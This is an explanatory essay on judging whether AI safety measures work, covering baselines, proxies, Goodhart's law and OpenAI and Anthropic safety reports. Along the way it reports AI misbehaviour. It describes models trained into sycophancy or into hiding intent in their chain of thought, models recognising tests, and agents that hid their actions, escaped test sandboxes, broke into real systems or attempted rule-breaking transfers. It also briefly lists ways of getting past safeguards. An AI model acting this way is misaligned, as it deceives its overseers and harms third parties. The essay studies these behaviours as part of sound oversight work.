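# How to tell whether an AI safety measure works

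## What it means for a safety measure to work

An AI safety measure, or safety intervention, is anything people do to make an AI system or its use less harmful. For example, a developer such as OpenAI might train a model to refuse certain requests, or a parliament might pass a law on AI. A measure works if less harm happens with it than would have happened without it. Much of the difficulty in judging a measure is that nobody can observe what would have happened without it.

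Governments and charities have long found it hard to tell whether job schemes, health campaigns and road rules work. The field of programme evaluation grew up around this problem, and its vocabulary applies to AI with little change.

AI safety measures vary widely. Some change the model. For example, developers can remove papers on dangerous pathogens from the text a model learns from, so that it doesn't pick up the knowledge. Others add a filter, a second program that reads what users type and what the model answers, and blocks some of it. Product features change the app people use to talk to the model; a chatbot might suggest a break after two hours of conversation. Company rules bind the developer's own staff. The best-known example is the safety framework, a published document in which a developer states which dangers it tests for and what it will do when a model crosses a threshold.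 *International AI Safety Report 2026* (Bengio, Clare and colleagues, 2026) counts twelve companies that published or updated one in 2025. Laws bind the developers. California's SB 53, for instance, sets transparency requirements for safety frameworks and incident reporting. Other measures fund people, such as fellowships that pay graduates to spend a few months on safety research under a mentor.

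Some of these measures address harm much more directly than others. A filter can stop a dangerous answer within a second. The fellowship makes people safer only if it produces a researcher who finds something that a developer then adopts.

### The chain from activity to harm

Evaluators draw the route from a measure to its result as a chain:

activity → output → intermediate outcome → final outcome

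An activity is something people did, such as consulting experts, running tests or publishing a policy. The output is what the activity directly delivered, such as a filter running on a stated share of conversations. An intermediate outcome is a change in how the system, its users or the company behaves. The final outcome, which many evaluators call the "impact", is a change in harm to people. A logic model is a diagram that links these stages with arrows. In one common example, a programme trains teachers, children with asthma learn to manage their condition, and their health improves. Each arrow stands for an if-then claim, and any of these claims can be false.

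A theory of change is the fuller argument behind the diagram. It covers why each step should lead to the next, what must be true for that to happen, and how good the evidence is. Carol Weiss, an American evaluation researcher, popularised the term in the 1990s. She suspected that complex programmes were hard to evaluate largely because the people behind them had never spelled out their assumptions. The UK Government's *Magenta Book* (2026), the central guidance on evaluation for British civil servants, puts assumptions between the stages of the chain about who takes up the measure, how their behaviour first changes, and what benefits and unintended effects follow. The UK Government also suggests working out a "negative programme theory", meaning all the reasons the steps might not happen.

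Suppose criminals use a company's chatbot to write phishing messages, the fake emails that trick people into giving up passwords or money. The company decides to build a filter against them. Its activity consists of interviewing fraud investigators, collecting thousands of sample requests and training a classifier, a small model that labels each request as phishing or not.

The first link, from this work to a filter in use, can fail for mundane reasons. The company may never deploy the filter. It may deploy it only in its own app, while criminals reach the model through the interface it sells to other software firms. Engineers may turn the filter off because it slows down replies, then forget to turn it back on.

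If the filter does run, the next question is whether the chatbot now produces fewer usable phishing messages. Criminals can respond to the filter by changing how they ask. Bengio and colleagues report that users can still sometimes get past current safeguards by rephrasing a request, splitting it into smaller steps, or using a language uncommon in the training data. A request for "a friendly reminder from a bank" may well pass. The filter can also wrongly block a bank employee who is writing a lesson on how to spot fraud, and the company ought to count such errors against the measure.

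A safety measure's effect also depends on what criminals do after a company's chatbot blocks them. Some give up. Others switch to a rival's chatbot or to an open-weight model, which anybody can download and run and whose safeguards are easier to remove. If they all switch, criminals use the company's chatbot less, but people receive just as many scam emails as before.

Even a real fall in phishing messages need not mean fewer victims. Spam filters might have caught the missing messages anyway. Or fraudsters might be limited by the supply of bank accounts that can receive stolen money, rather than by their ability to write messages.

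Some invented numbers make the losses along the chain visible. Let criminals make 1,000 phishing requests a day. The filter's coverage is 60% of traffic, so 600 of the requests pass through it. It flags 80% of those and blocks 480. If half of the blocked criminals get their text elsewhere, 240 messages go unwritten:

1,000 × 0.60 × 0.80 × 0.50 = 240

So a filter that catches 80% of phishing requests in the company's tests prevents 24% of phishing by the chatbot's users. If the chatbot had been the source of one phishing message in twenty worldwide, the total falls by 1.2%, which is too little to stand out in fraud statistics. Both reductions are probably overestimates, because they assume that criminals are spread evenly over the covered and uncovered traffic, when they have good reason to move to the uncovered part.

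### Baseline, counterfactual and proxy

A baseline is the value of an indicator before the measure starts, and evaluators compare later values with it. Suppose the company samples conversations in March, before the launch, and finds 40 phishing messages per million. In May, with the filter on, it finds 30. Without data from March, the company would have no baseline for the May figure. The UK Government advises evaluators to plan such data collection before a measure starts, because planning it later can limit what an evaluation is able to establish.

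The counterfactual is what would have happened without the measure: here, the rate in a May without the filter. It is easy to mistake the baseline for it. But police might have broken up a large gang in April, so that the rate would have dropped to 31 anyway, and then the filter prevented 1 message per million and not 10. Or phishing might have been growing fast, and May without the filter would have brought 50. In that case the filter prevented 20, twice what the comparison of March with May suggests. In general:

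change since the baseline = effect of the measure + change that would have happened anyway

A company that publishes only the left-hand side does not show how much of it comes from each of the two terms on the right. The UK Government's list of things that can contribute to the last term includes broader trends, coincidence, other interventions and selection bias, which arises when the people who got the measure already differed from those who did not.

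This is why monitoring an outcome does not show that the measure caused it. In the UK Government's scheme, monitoring means asking "Did we do what we said we would do?" and tracking the success metrics over time. An impact evaluation estimates how much of the change the measure produced, often by comparison with a group or period that the measure did not affect. The UK Government's companion guide, *Test and Learn*, uses the term causal inference for deciding whether an outcome was produced by an intervention, other factors or chance. A process evaluation examines how the measure was delivered. If the phishing rate does not change, the company can use a process evaluation to find out whether the filter was a bad idea or was switched off.

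A proxy is something people measure in place of the outcome that matters because it is easier to observe. The phishing rate in sampled conversations is already a proxy. The outcome that matters is how much money people lose, which the company cannot see in its own logs. Much of the evidence on AI safety consists of proxies, typically scores on a set of test prompts, and these are often good enough. A proxy misleads people when it tracks the outcome less closely than they assume. Bengio and colleagues describe a study of language models that researchers had trained to sound warm or empathetic. The models became 10 to 30 percentage points more likely to make errors such as promoting conspiracy theories or offering unsafe medical advice, but their benchmark scores were similar to those of more reliable models, so anyone who checked only the benchmarks would have judged the change harmless.

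### Why AI makes this hard

The harms that worry people most are rare. If a chatbot gives dangerous advice once in ten million conversations, a sample of 10,000 ordinary conversations will almost certainly contain no case, with or without a safeguard. For the worst harms, there may be no cases to count. Bengio and colleagues recount that several developers released models with additional safeguards in 2025 because testing could not rule out that the models would help novices develop biological weapons. A year without an attack could equally mean that the safeguards worked, that the models could never have helped, or that nobody tried.

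Outsiders also lack data, because developers keep private much of what they know about problems during development and a model's results in internal tests. Some of this secrecy is justified, for example by security, but it lets the company that adopted a safety measure choose the indicator, the baseline and the date of publication. Independent researchers cannot easily make the comparison themselves by training one leading model with a safeguard and one without, because a single such model costs hundreds of millions of dollars to develop.

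Models also change quickly, and new versions can arrive within weeks of each other. Bengio and colleagues note that capabilities improve from month to month, while major laws take years to draft and implement. The UK Government considers experiments and similar methods more feasible when both the measure and the system around it stay fairly stable. In the phishing example, a new model in April would spoil the comparison of March with May, because nobody could separate the filter's effect from the new model's. The company may also have retired the model by the time a careful study of it appears.

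The last difficulty is Goodhart's law. In 1975, the British economist Charles Goodhart observed of monetary policy that statistical regularities tend to collapse once somebody uses them for control. The usual paraphrase is that when a measure (in the sense of an indicator) becomes a target, it stops being a good measure. A proxy ordinarily tracks an outcome because the same things move both. Once people are rewarded for moving the proxy, they have a reason to use any method that moves it, including methods that don't affect the outcome, which are often easier. If the phishing team's bonus depends on the number of blocked requests, the quickest way to raise that number is to make the filter fire at weaker signs of fraud, and many of the new blocks will hit innocent people.

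In AI this can happen even when everyone acts in good faith, because training itself optimises a proxy. Developers train models on human judgements of their answers, but approval is only a proxy for helpfulness. Too much optimisation for approval can make a model deceptive or sycophantic, meaning that it flatters the user. Bengio and colleagues give another example. Developers can monitor a model's chain of thought, the text in which it reasons before it answers, for signs of harmful intent. If they also train the model until that text looks benign, the model can learn misleading behaviour instead, and a benign-looking chain of thought is no longer much evidence of harmless intent. Models also now more often distinguish tests from real use, which weakens any indicator based only on tests.

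### What activity reports are good for

Many public accounts of safety measures report only what the developer did, such as how many experts it consulted, how many tests it ran, and when a policy took effect. These records are useful because a filter that never ran prevented nothing, and a record of activity and coverage is the easiest way to find that out. They also support accountability. If a company promised outside testing before each release, a dated report lets regulators and journalists hold it to that promise. The UK Government names learning and accountability as the two main reasons for evaluation.

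When a measure is new, there may be little evidence of whether it reduces harm. Bengio and colleagues judge it too soon to assess in detail how recent legal requirements in the European Union, South Korea and California will affect companies' practices or the risks themselves, and they find limited evidence that AI risk management in general works in the real world. They call the resulting problem for governments an "evidence dilemma", because acting early may entrench measures that achieve nothing, while waiting for conclusive data may leave people exposed in the meantime. A developer with a new model faces much the same choice. Requiring proof of reduced harm before anyone can introduce a measure would rule out most measures, including some good ones.

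In some fields, reporting outputs is nearly enough to show that a measure works. A clinic that reports how many children it vaccinated against measles need not prove again that the vaccine works, because trials established that long ago. The UK Government applies the same reasoning when it asks for only light monitoring of low-risk, low-priority measures with good evidence behind them. Few AI safety measures have comparable evidence. For most of them, the number of experts involved or tests run indicates how much work a company did, but not whether that work made anyone safer.

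## Reading a safety report: what was done and what was shown

Developers describe their safety work in blog posts, system cards (documents covering a new model's tests and safeguards) and longer risk reports. These texts tend to mix what staff did, what the tests found and what the company hopes will follow, sometimes within one paragraph. A reader can separate the three by underlining each statement about safety and noting its place on the chain from activity to final outcome. For example, "We consulted psychiatrists" is an activity, and "parents can now receive alerts" is an output.

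Verbs such as "strengthen" and "expand" need care because they sound like results. In an undated statement on community safety, OpenAI writes that it has "continued expanding our safeguards to help ChatGPT better recognize subtle signs of risk". "Expanding" describes the work and "to help" introduces its purpose, but the sentence contains no evidence that ChatGPT now recognises more of those signs.

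For an activity or an output, it is usually enough to know that the thing happened, when, and on how much of the traffic. A claim about behaviour or harm needs more, and a reader should look for seven items:

1. **Event.** What exactly did someone count? An "unsafe response" could be one that describes a method of self-harm, or one that merely fails to mention a helpline.
2. **Denominator.** Out of how many chances? Ten failures in 100 conversations and ten in a million call for very different reactions.
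3. **Baseline.** What was the rate before the measure, or without it?
4. **Sample.** How many cases did the testers examine, and where did they get them? Staff may have written the prompts themselves, or picked the hardest ones from real use.
5. **Uncertainty.** How much could the figure have moved by luck?
6. **Measurer.** Who ran the test, and who or what judged the answers?
7. **Failure condition.** What result would have led the developer to conclude that the measure did not work?

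Readers can't work out how large a change was without knowing which event was counted, the denominator and the baseline. The sample, the uncertainty and who did the measuring affect how far they can trust the result. The failure condition shows whether the test could have produced a result unfavorable to the developer.

Specialists use longer lists. McCaslin, Alaga, Nedungadi and colleagues (2025) consulted 23 experts from government, civil society, universities and AI companies to write *STREAM (ChemBio)*, a standard for reporting tests of chemical and biological knowledge. Its 28 criteria include whether human graders agreed with one another. But a developer can fill in such a form completely for a badly designed test. *Evaluation Cards* (2026), which proposes a common format for test results, warns of "safetywashing", in which developers present complete paperwork as proof of a rigorous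 evaluation. The seven items let a reader see what somebody measured, but the reader still has to judge whether it was the right thing to measure.

### OpenAI's post on sensitive conversations

OpenAI described two changes to ChatGPT in the blog post *Helping ChatGPT better recognize context in sensitive conversations* (14 May 2026). It trained the model to notice warning signs that build up over a long conversation. It also introduced "safety summaries", short notes on earlier conversations that the system keeps for a limited time and uses only when there is a serious safety concern. If a user talks of despair on Monday and asks an ordinary-sounding question about medication on Tuesday, the note is meant to help the model connect the two.

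The activities described in the post are more than two years of work with mental health experts, some of whom advised on when the system should write a summary and how long the model should take it into account. The outputs are the retrained model and the summaries. OpenAI gives no coverage figure, such as how many conversations trigger a summary. It also doesn't claim that fewer users came to harm, so the post reports nothing for the last step of the chain.

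OpenAI reports that safe-response performance in tests "improved by 50%" in long single conversations about suicide and self-harm, and by 16% in conversations about harming others. When the warning signs appeared in separate conversations, the performance of GPT-5.5 Instant, then ChatGPT's default model, improved by 39% for suicide and self-harm and 52% for harm to others.

OpenAI published no starting rate for any of these figures, and the meaning of "50%" depends on it heavily:

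| Reading of "improved by 50%" | Safe before | Safe after | Fall in failures |
|---|---|---|---|
| Relative increase | 20% | 30% | one eighth (80% to 70%) |
| Relative increase | 40% | 60% | one third (60% to 40%) |
| Relative increase | 60% | 90% | three quarters (40% to 10%) |
| Percentage points | 40% | 90% | five sixths (60% to 10%) |

In general, if a share *p* of responses was safe at the start and that share grew by a fraction *g*, failures fell by

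*g* × *p* / (1 − *p*)

The same 50% can therefore describe a model that still fails in 70% of cases or one that fails in 10%. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-5 System Card* (2025) was a little easier to interpret because it reported a 65–80% fall in the failures themselves.

No share can exceed 100%, so if the 50% improvement was relative, at most two thirds of responses were safe before the update, and at least a third were not. If OpenAI meant percentage points, at least half were not. OpenAI designed these tests to be difficult, so neither number estimates how often ChatGPT failed real users. Still, "improved by 50%" and "previously failed at least a third of the time" both follow from the same result, and they leave rather different impressions.

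OpenAI also gives little detail on the other items. It counts "the intended safe response" without defining it or giving an example, so a curt refusal might count as a success. It doesn't give the number of test conversations or any margin of error, or say what result would have made it withdraw the update. The tests were internal, and OpenAI doesn't say whether people or another model judged the answers.

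OpenAI reports its results for the summaries better. It scored them in more than 4,000 evaluations and published the averages for both relevance to safety (4.93 out of 5) and factual accuracy (a less flattering 4.34). But an average can hide a minority of bad summaries. If 78% of summaries scored 5 and 22% scored 2, the average would be 4.34, and about one in five users with a summary would have a seriously inaccurate one influencing later answers. The share of summaries that scored below an acceptable level would have been more useful.

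OpenAI also deserves credit for checking ordinary chats, because a model that treated every sad remark as an emergency would do very well on the crisis tests but be miserable to use. It reports that responses in everyday conversations stayed "broadly comparable" and that users had no meaningful preference between answers with and without the summaries. It gives no figures for these results either, but many developers' announcements show no sign of any check for side effects.

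The post is fair evidence that ChatGPT improved on OpenAI's own difficult tests, but the size of the improvement and its effect in real conversations remain unknown. A sentence like this one, with invented numbers, would have given the size: "In 400 test conversations, the share of safe responses rose from 52% to 78%, each give or take 5 points." OpenAI has since published a figure closer to this form. According to Digital Trends' *ChatGPT's yes-man era may finally be coming to an end*, the company reported that newer models followed its safety policies in about 99% of responses in long simulated conversations about self-harm, against 86% for an earlier model. Failures in the test therefore fell from about 14 in 100 to about 1.

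### More and less specific claims

Ten days before its May post, OpenAI had published a much more informative document, the *GPT-5.5 Instant System Card* (2026). It includes a test in which simulated users hold long conversations about self-harm and try to get the model to give bad answers.

| Item | OpenAI's post: "improved by 50%" | OpenAI's system card: simulated self-harm conversations |
|---|---|---|
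| Event | "Intended safe response", without a definition | A message that complies with OpenAI's safety policies |
| Denominator | Test conversations or responses, unclear which | All the model's messages in the simulations |
| Baseline | None | 92.4% for the previous model, GPT-5.3 Instant (new model: 91.3%) |
| Sample | Imitations of high-risk situations, no number | Hostile simulated users, no number |
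| Uncertainty | None | None for this result |
| Measurer | OpenAI | OpenAI |
| Failure condition | None | None |

The card is clearer about the event, the denominator and the baseline, so readers can see that the new model did slightly worse than the old one. OpenAI must have used a different test for the May post, since a score of 91% cannot rise by 39% or 50%. OpenAI adds that it saw no increase in undesirable responses about self-harm when it tried the model on live users, and that it will investigate the differences between its offline and online results.

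In *GPT 5.5: The System Card*, a review of the card for the larger GPT-5.5 model, Zvi Mowshowitz objects that OpenAI's mental health tests measure only whether a response broke the company's policy, when the most important question is whether it helped or harmed the user. A response can follow the policy and be useless to someone in distress. Policy violations can also be hard to count. When GPT-5.5 scored only 0.868 on hateful content, OpenAI looked into the cases and attributed the score to requests to translate offensive text, which its policies permit.

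Sample size matters too. In the GPT-5.5 Instant card, OpenAI also compared the new model with its predecessor on difficult prompts and marked the changes that were statistically significant, meaning larger than chance alone would be likely to produce. On sexual content, the share of safe responses fell from 85.7% to 80.6%, which OpenAI marked as significant. On hateful content it fell further, from 90.4% to 82.7%, so failures nearly doubled, but OpenAI called the models comparable because this change was not significant. The most likely explanation is that the hateful content test had fewer prompts. Without the number of prompts in each test, a reader cannot tell whether safety stayed about the same or the test was too small to detect a change.

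The same card reports one result in enough detail for a reader to judge it. To look for gender bias, OpenAI ran more than 600 prompts in which a user gives a typically male or female name and then makes a request, such as for a fairy tale. It used GPT-4o, an older model whose ratings it had found to agree with human ones, to judge whether the answers differed in ways that reflected harmful stereotypes. The new model scored 0.0101, where lower is better, and two predecessors scored 0.0072 and 0.0093, with overlapping confidence intervals. OpenAI warns that it chose prompts far more likely to provoke bias than normal use. It doesn't say what score would have counted as failure, but a reader can conclude that bias did not detectably decrease and may have increased slightly.

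In its August 2026 risk report, Anthropic gave an unusually concrete figure about the coverage of one of its safeguards, which The Next Web reported under the headline *Anthropic ran 133 million contractor chats with its bioweapon filters off*. This is a claim about an output, so it rests mainly on the event and the count. Dividing the count by the total number of conversations in the same period would give the share that ran without the filters. The figure is more useful than a general assurance that filters protect Anthropic's models, because it identifies where they did not.

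Announcements of new features are usually among the vaguer safety reports. Business Standard's *OpenAI to alert 'Trusted Contact' if it detects potential self-harm risk* reports that in February 2026 Meta announced that Instagram would alert parents when teenagers repeatedly searched for suicide-related content. In May OpenAI introduced a similar alert for adults who nominate a friend or relative. It said staff would aim to review each case within an hour, a target that outsiders could later hold it to. But as Business Standard describes them, neither announcement shows how many dangerous situations the alerts catch or whether a parent's intervention helps.

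Sometimes even the output needs checking. For its *ChatGPT for Teens Risk Assessment* of October 2026, the Youth AI Safety Institute had testers discuss suicidal thoughts, self-harm or disordered eating explicitly on more than a dozen new accounts linked to a parent's, and no alert arrived. That is too few accounts to estimate a failure rate precisely, but enough to doubt that the alerts work reliably.

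### When test results do not support the conclusion

Developers also test whether a model is dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. They might ask it to correct errors in virology experiments or to break into a practice computer network. Because developers usually claim that the model lacks a dangerous ability, it is especially important that they state which score would indicate danger. Otherwise, a reader cannot tell whether the reported score is reassuring.

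*AI companies' eval reports mostly don't support their claims* (Stein-Perlman, 2025) argued that OpenAI, Google DeepMind and Anthropic published test results, often with high scores, and then declared their models safe without explaining how the results supported that conclusion. For example, OpenAI judged o3, a model it released in April 2025, to be "on the cusp" of meaningfully helping novices create known biological threats, but not yet there. It reported four biology tests. On one, o3 scored so well that OpenAI considered the test hardly able to measure further improvement, and on the other three it matched or beat human experts. Stein-Perlman pointed out that these results, if anything, suggest a dangerous ability, and that OpenAI did not explain what would have changed its mind.

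Stein-Perlman's second charge was that companies often tested their models badly. A model's score depends on elicitation, the effort testers put into getting its best performance, for example by supplying the right tools or allowing several attempts. Meta had concluded from its own tests that a model lacked dangerous hacking skills. When other researchers repeated some of these tests with better elicitation, the score on one set rose from 5% to 100%. Stein-Perlman accepts that the model wasn't dangerous, but Meta's tests could not establish this because they would also have missed a dangerous model.

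Stein-Perlman described his elicitation examples as cherry-picked, because companies published too little for a systematic comparison. That October, Reed, McCaslin and Righetti (2025) made a narrower but more systematic check in *What do model reports say about their ChemBio benchmark evaluations?*, comparing three reports from spring 2025 with the STREAM criteria. For its best-documented test, OpenAI's o3 report at least partly met 11 of the 20 applicable criteria, Anthropic's Claude Opus 4 report 11 of 23, and Google DeepMind's Gemini 2.5 Pro report 5 of 19. None of the three reports gave concrete conditions under which the developer would have abandoned its conclusion. The researchers were judging the companies by a standard they had helped to write, and they concede that reasonable people could score some criteria differently.

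They also show how much an undisclosed choice can matter. OpenAI tested o3 on virology questions with one correct option each, and o3 scored 59%, the same as its predecessor o1. The test's creators preferred a harder version in which the model must pick out every correct option. On that version, o3 scored 44% and o1 scored 35%, so a reader of OpenAI's report would have missed the improvement.

None of the companies answered Stein-Perlman in the discussion under his post. One commenter defended Anthropic's high thresholds because a model can excel at short test questions and still be unable to carry out a long project. The argument is reasonable, but the companies would have to make it themselves and say what evidence would refute it. Even this commenter thought Anthropic's lack of transparency was a problem. Reed and colleagues sent their assessments to the companies' safety teams before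 publication and considered the objections they received.

By 2026 part of the gap had closed, in one case because the developer had stopped making the disputed claim. OpenAI treats GPT-5.5 Instant as highly capable in biology and chemistry and applies the safeguards its rules require at that level. OpenAI therefore no longer needs low test scores to justify the release, but it does need to show that the safeguards work.

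Anthropic's risk report of February 2026 argued that there was very little risk of a catastrophe from its model Claude Opus 4.6 automating scientific research. Because most of the relevant tests had become too easy for the model, the company relied mainly on a survey of 16 employees, who were asked whether the model could replace an entry-level researcher within three months. METR, a research organisation that tests AI models for dangerous abilities, examined the survey in its *Review of "Risks from automated R&D" section in the Anthropic Risk Report* (2026). The lowest answer available was "<50% chance", so an employee who put the chance at 1% would have given the same answer as one who put it at 49%. Five employees initially gave a higher answer. Anthropic contacted them to clarify their replies, then reported that no participant believed the model met the threshold. In the original version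 of its review, METR objected that one of the five had never directly answered the question, and that Anthropic had counted the missing answer as a no.

METR agreed that the risk was very low, but concluded that Anthropic's evidence was inadequate to establish this. METR relied instead on its own tests and on months of public use without credible reports of the model automating a dangerous field of research. Still, Anthropic partly addressed Stein-Perlman's complaint by letting outsiders inspect its evidence and publish this verdict. METR (2026) judged Anthropic's separate report on the risk that Opus 4.6 might sabotage its users or developers more favourably, finding that it generally represented the evidence clearly.

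### What developers may reasonably withhold

There are good reasons to leave some details out of a safety report. A test question about making a pathogen more dangerous could help someone do it, and a list of prompts that defeat a filter would help people get past it. Publishing a test can also spoil it, because later models may learn the answers from the internet. Developers regard some elicitation methods as trade secrets. And people who talked to a model about suicide should not have to see their conversation published, even without their name.

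These reasons apply mostly to the material behind a result. *NeurIPS Should Require Reproducibility Standards for Frontier AI Safety Claims* (2026), a proposal addressed to a leading machine-learning conference, gives the example of a claim that a model refuses 99% of jailbreaks, which are prompts written to get round its safeguards. A researcher would need the prompts, the scoring rules and a copy of the model to check this claim fully. Developers typically keep the prompts private and leave out the scoring rules. The danger of misuse is a much better reason for withholding the prompts than for withholding the scoring rules.

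Developers can almost always report the denominator, the baseline, the sample's size and general source, the uncertainty, and who did the measuring. A result such as "from 52% to 78% in 400 test conversations" doesn't expose any user or give attackers useful information. A breakdown by type of attack might show criminals where a filter is weakest, and a count of two or three unusual cases might identify someone, but an overall figure avoids both problems. Developers can also report rates from real use while protecting privacy. OpenAI, for example, removes identifying details from conversations and then uses them to estimate how often GPT-5.5 produces forbidden content.

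Describing the event takes a little more work. A developer can publish its definition of a failure and one example with the dangerous part, such as the name of a pathogen, blacked out. Developers sometimes resist publishing a failure condition because they weigh many kinds of evidence together and don't want a rigid threshold to bind them. Reed and colleagues suggest that developers publish an indicative list of results that would have raised their estimate of the risk, and remain free to revise the list. OpenAI already keeps such thresholds internally.

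The silence may also be self-interested. Families have sued OpenAI over conversations that they say contributed to suicides, which gives the company an obvious incentive not to publish how often its model used to fail. That is understandable, but a reported improvement is still hard to interpret without a baseline.

When details must stay private, an outside reviewer can read them and report whether they support the public claim. METR has done this several times. METR (2025) read both the full and redacted versions of an earlier Anthropic report and judged the redactions justified on balance. For the *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026), Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR more direct access to private information, and more editorial independence, than reviewers had received before.

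The terms of such a review limit how far a reader can rely on it. METR says in *How we recommend assessing risks of loss of control* that it takes no payment for this work, though it accepts free access to the companies' models. When METR reviewed Anthropic's February report, Anthropic could have blocked publication of the review. It did not, and it removed nothing. METR disclosed the arrangement and hopes to limit future companies to redactions. When a developer cites an outside review, the reader should find out who paid for it, what the reviewers saw, and whether the developer could have blocked its publication.

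## Stating the intended effect and choosing indicators

Almost any result can satisfy a goal like "make the chatbot safer". A drop in phishing would count, but so would better answers about medication with no change in phishing. The team behind a measure should therefore write down, before anyone collects data, which result would count as success and which as failure.

### Writing the statement

The statement should settle which event ought to become rarer, among whom, by how much, by when, at what acceptable cost, and what result would show that the measure failed. For the phishing filter, the company might write the following in July (all the numbers are invented):

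> In September, accounts with the filter will produce at least 50% fewer usable phishing messages per million conversations than accounts without it. We expect about 20 instead of 40. A usable phishing message pretends to come from a real organisation, asks for money, a password or bank details, and needs no further editing. We will count messages from all customers, both in our app and at firms that use our API. A random tenth of accounts will not get the filter until October, so that we can measure the rate without it. Reviewers who do not know which accounts had the filter will judge the messages. The filter may block at most 1 in 1,000 harmless requests for help with an email. If phishing falls by less than 25%, or the filter blocks more harmless requests than this limit, we will report that it failed and redesign or withdraw it. If phishing falls by at least 25% but less than 50%, we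 will report that the filter missed its target and keep it while we improve it.

Each detail in the statement removes a way to make the filter look more effective than it is. Without a definition of "usable", a reviewer could decide later that a message with a spelling mistake doesn't count. If the statement left out the firms that use the interface, the company could report only on its own app, where the filter may work best.

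Suppose 100,000 in every million conversations contain a harmless request for help with an email. If the measure wrongly blocks 1 in 1,000 of these requests, it will stop 100 of them for every 20 phishing messages it prevents. That may be acceptable, since a blocked user can rephrase and a fraud victim may lose their savings, but the company should decide this before it sees results it may want to defend.

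Writing the statement early matters because a large dataset allows many comparisons. If phishing fell by only 10%, someone would probably notice that messages impersonating banks fell by 60%, and the announcement would report that figure instead. Researchers guard against this with preregistration, which means depositing a dated plan before they collect data. *Evaluating Human-AI Safety* (Vaccaro, Song and colleagues, 2026) recommends preregistration for studies of dangerous misuse. Because these plans can contain sensitive details, the paper suggests that national AI safety institutes keep them in a restricted register and review the methods first. For a phishing filter, leaving a dated copy with an outside auditor would be enough.

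A statement of the intended effect should specify the models as well as the users. *Policy-Invisible Violations in LLM-Based Agents* (2026) describes tests of agents, which are AI systems that carry out tasks with software tools. Adding an organisation's general rules to the agents' instructions cut violations from 286 in 300 risky cases to 122 in 300. The result is clear, with a baseline and a denominator, and the researchers also tracked violations in harmless cases. But Claude Sonnet 4.6 still broke the rules in 15 of its 60 risky cases, and GPT-5.4 nano in 51 of 60. A company using GPT-5.4 nano would therefore get little from the measure, even though it works well on average.

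### Indicators for six kinds of measure

The statement of the filter's intended effect uses one indicator of success and one of unwanted effects. The table lists candidate indicators for six common measures, ordered along the chain from activity to harm.

| Measure | Activity count often reported | Output | Intermediate outcome | Final outcome | Side effect to track |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Refusal training | Experts consulted, training examples written | Share of users on the retrained model | Share of harmful requests, including rephrased ones, that get usable help | Harm done by people who had the model's help | Refusals of harmless requests |
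| Misuse filter | Test prompts written | Share of traffic that passes through the filter | Usable phishing messages per million conversations | Money lost to phishing | Harmless requests blocked, slower replies |
| Crisis response | Clinicians consulted | Share of crisis conversations in which the new response appears | Share of users in crisis who contact a helpline or someone they trust | Suicide attempts and deaths among users | Crisis messages to people who are not in crisis |
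| Limits on an agent's permissions | Rules written, permissions reviewed | Share of agent runs, including internal ones, with the limits on | Forbidden actions attempted and completed, per 1,000 opportunities | Money or data lost through agents' actions | Legitimate tasks left unfinished |
| Incident reporting | Reports filed | Share of known incidents reported on time | Days from the event to its discovery and repair | Harm from repeats of a known failure | Staff time, vaguer records if staff fear blame |
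| Restricted access to a model | Applicants screened | Share of the model's users who passed the checks | What people without approval can do with the AI still open to them | Attacks carried out with the model's help | Legitimate researchers refused or delayed |

An evaluator should choose an indicator from the latest stage at which the measure could plausibly produce a visible change. For one company's phishing filter, that indicator is the rate of phishing messages, because the filter would barely change national fraud losses.

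The side effect needs a limit of its own, since a chatbot that refuses every request involving email will produce no phishing at all.

### Coverage

The first indicator to check is the output, because a safeguard that exists may not be in force. At a briefing on 29 September 2026, two researchers at GovAI, an AI policy think tank, argued that this happens inside the laboratories that build the most powerful models. Gioino (2026), in *'We can't trust them completely'*, quotes one of them, Alan Chan, as saying that "internal safeguards have not been deployed" on models that outsiders have yet to see. Chan thought this was potentially a factor in some recent incidents, though he named no specific case. His colleague Sam Manning added that the agents in one incident had tried to hide what they had done and alter the records of their reasoning. A monitor that relies on those records would then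 detect less than its coverage figure suggests.

In July, OpenAI's agents escaped from a hacking test and broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. OpenAI said its safeguards were "intentionally not enabled" during the test. Anthropic then searched 141,006 of its own test runs and found six in which Claude models had broken into the real systems of three organisations (*Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations*, 2026). The models had their safety training but ran without the filters and monitoring that Anthropic uses on its public versions.

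Anthropic says hacking tests normally run without safeguards, which makes sense because testers want to know what the model itself can do. A sealed test environment was supposed to replace the safeguards, but because of a misunderstanding with an outside partner, it had internet access. Anthropic says the safeguards on its public models would have blocked the behaviour, but it gives no test result to support this. If Anthropic is right, a report that these safeguards covered all public traffic would have been true but irrelevant to the break-ins.

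Safeguards can cover most runs but miss most dangerous attempts. Suppose a company runs its agents a million times in a month. Customers account for 990,000 of those runs, all with safeguards, and make 10 dangerous attempts. The other 10,000 runs are internal hacking tests without safeguards, and they include 90 dangerous attempts. The safeguards then cover 99% of runs but only 10% of dangerous attempts. A company can rarely count attempts this exactly, but it can at least report coverage separately for customers, employees, tests and outside partners.

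In its follow-up, *Improving our alignment and security efforts* (2026), Anthropic concedes that its earlier monitoring work had missed evaluations, where it generally reviewed only a sample of transcripts after the fact. It has since extended monitoring to "most other forms" of internal agent use, which could mean 55% or 95%. It does give a number for the product engineers it moved to security, reliability and privacy work earlier in the year (roughly 150), but this measures activity rather than effect.

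A safeguard can also run as intended and have no effect because people ignore it. Anthropic found that reviewers had sometimes dismissed its monitors' warnings about flawed training tasks as false alarms, so those tasks stayed in use longer than they should have. Coverage should include only the cases where a person or an automatic block would have acted on a warning.

The July incidents also show why the table counts days from the event. Anthropic identified all three within a day of starting its review and notified the organisations three days later, which is fast. But the earliest break-ins dated from April, and neither of the two organisations Anthropic managed to reach had noticed anything. A reporting deadline that starts at discovery would not count those three months.

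### When no harm occurs

Even with full coverage, unsafe behaviour can go unnoticed when no harm is recorded. *The Causal Impact of Tool Affordance on Safety Alignment in LLM Agents* (Yu, Carroll and Bentley, 2026) describes a simulated bank in which an agent handled transfers. The rules capped each transfer at $1,000 and forbade splitting larger sums. None of the requests came from attackers, but many contained a complication, such as arithmetic, an emergency or a claim of authority.

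Yu and colleagues ran each request in three versions. In the first, the model could only talk. In the second, it could make transfers, but the software blocked forbidden ones, which gave an attempt rate. In the third, the software recorded violations but let them through, which gave an effect rate. On requests that needed arithmetic, Llama 3.1 70B, an open-weight model from Meta, attempted a forbidden transfer in 82% of cases in the second version, and violations took effect in 41% of cases in the third. When the model could only talk, it never proposed breaking the rules. A bank that counted only its losses in the second version would have found none and might have concluded that the agent respected the limit.

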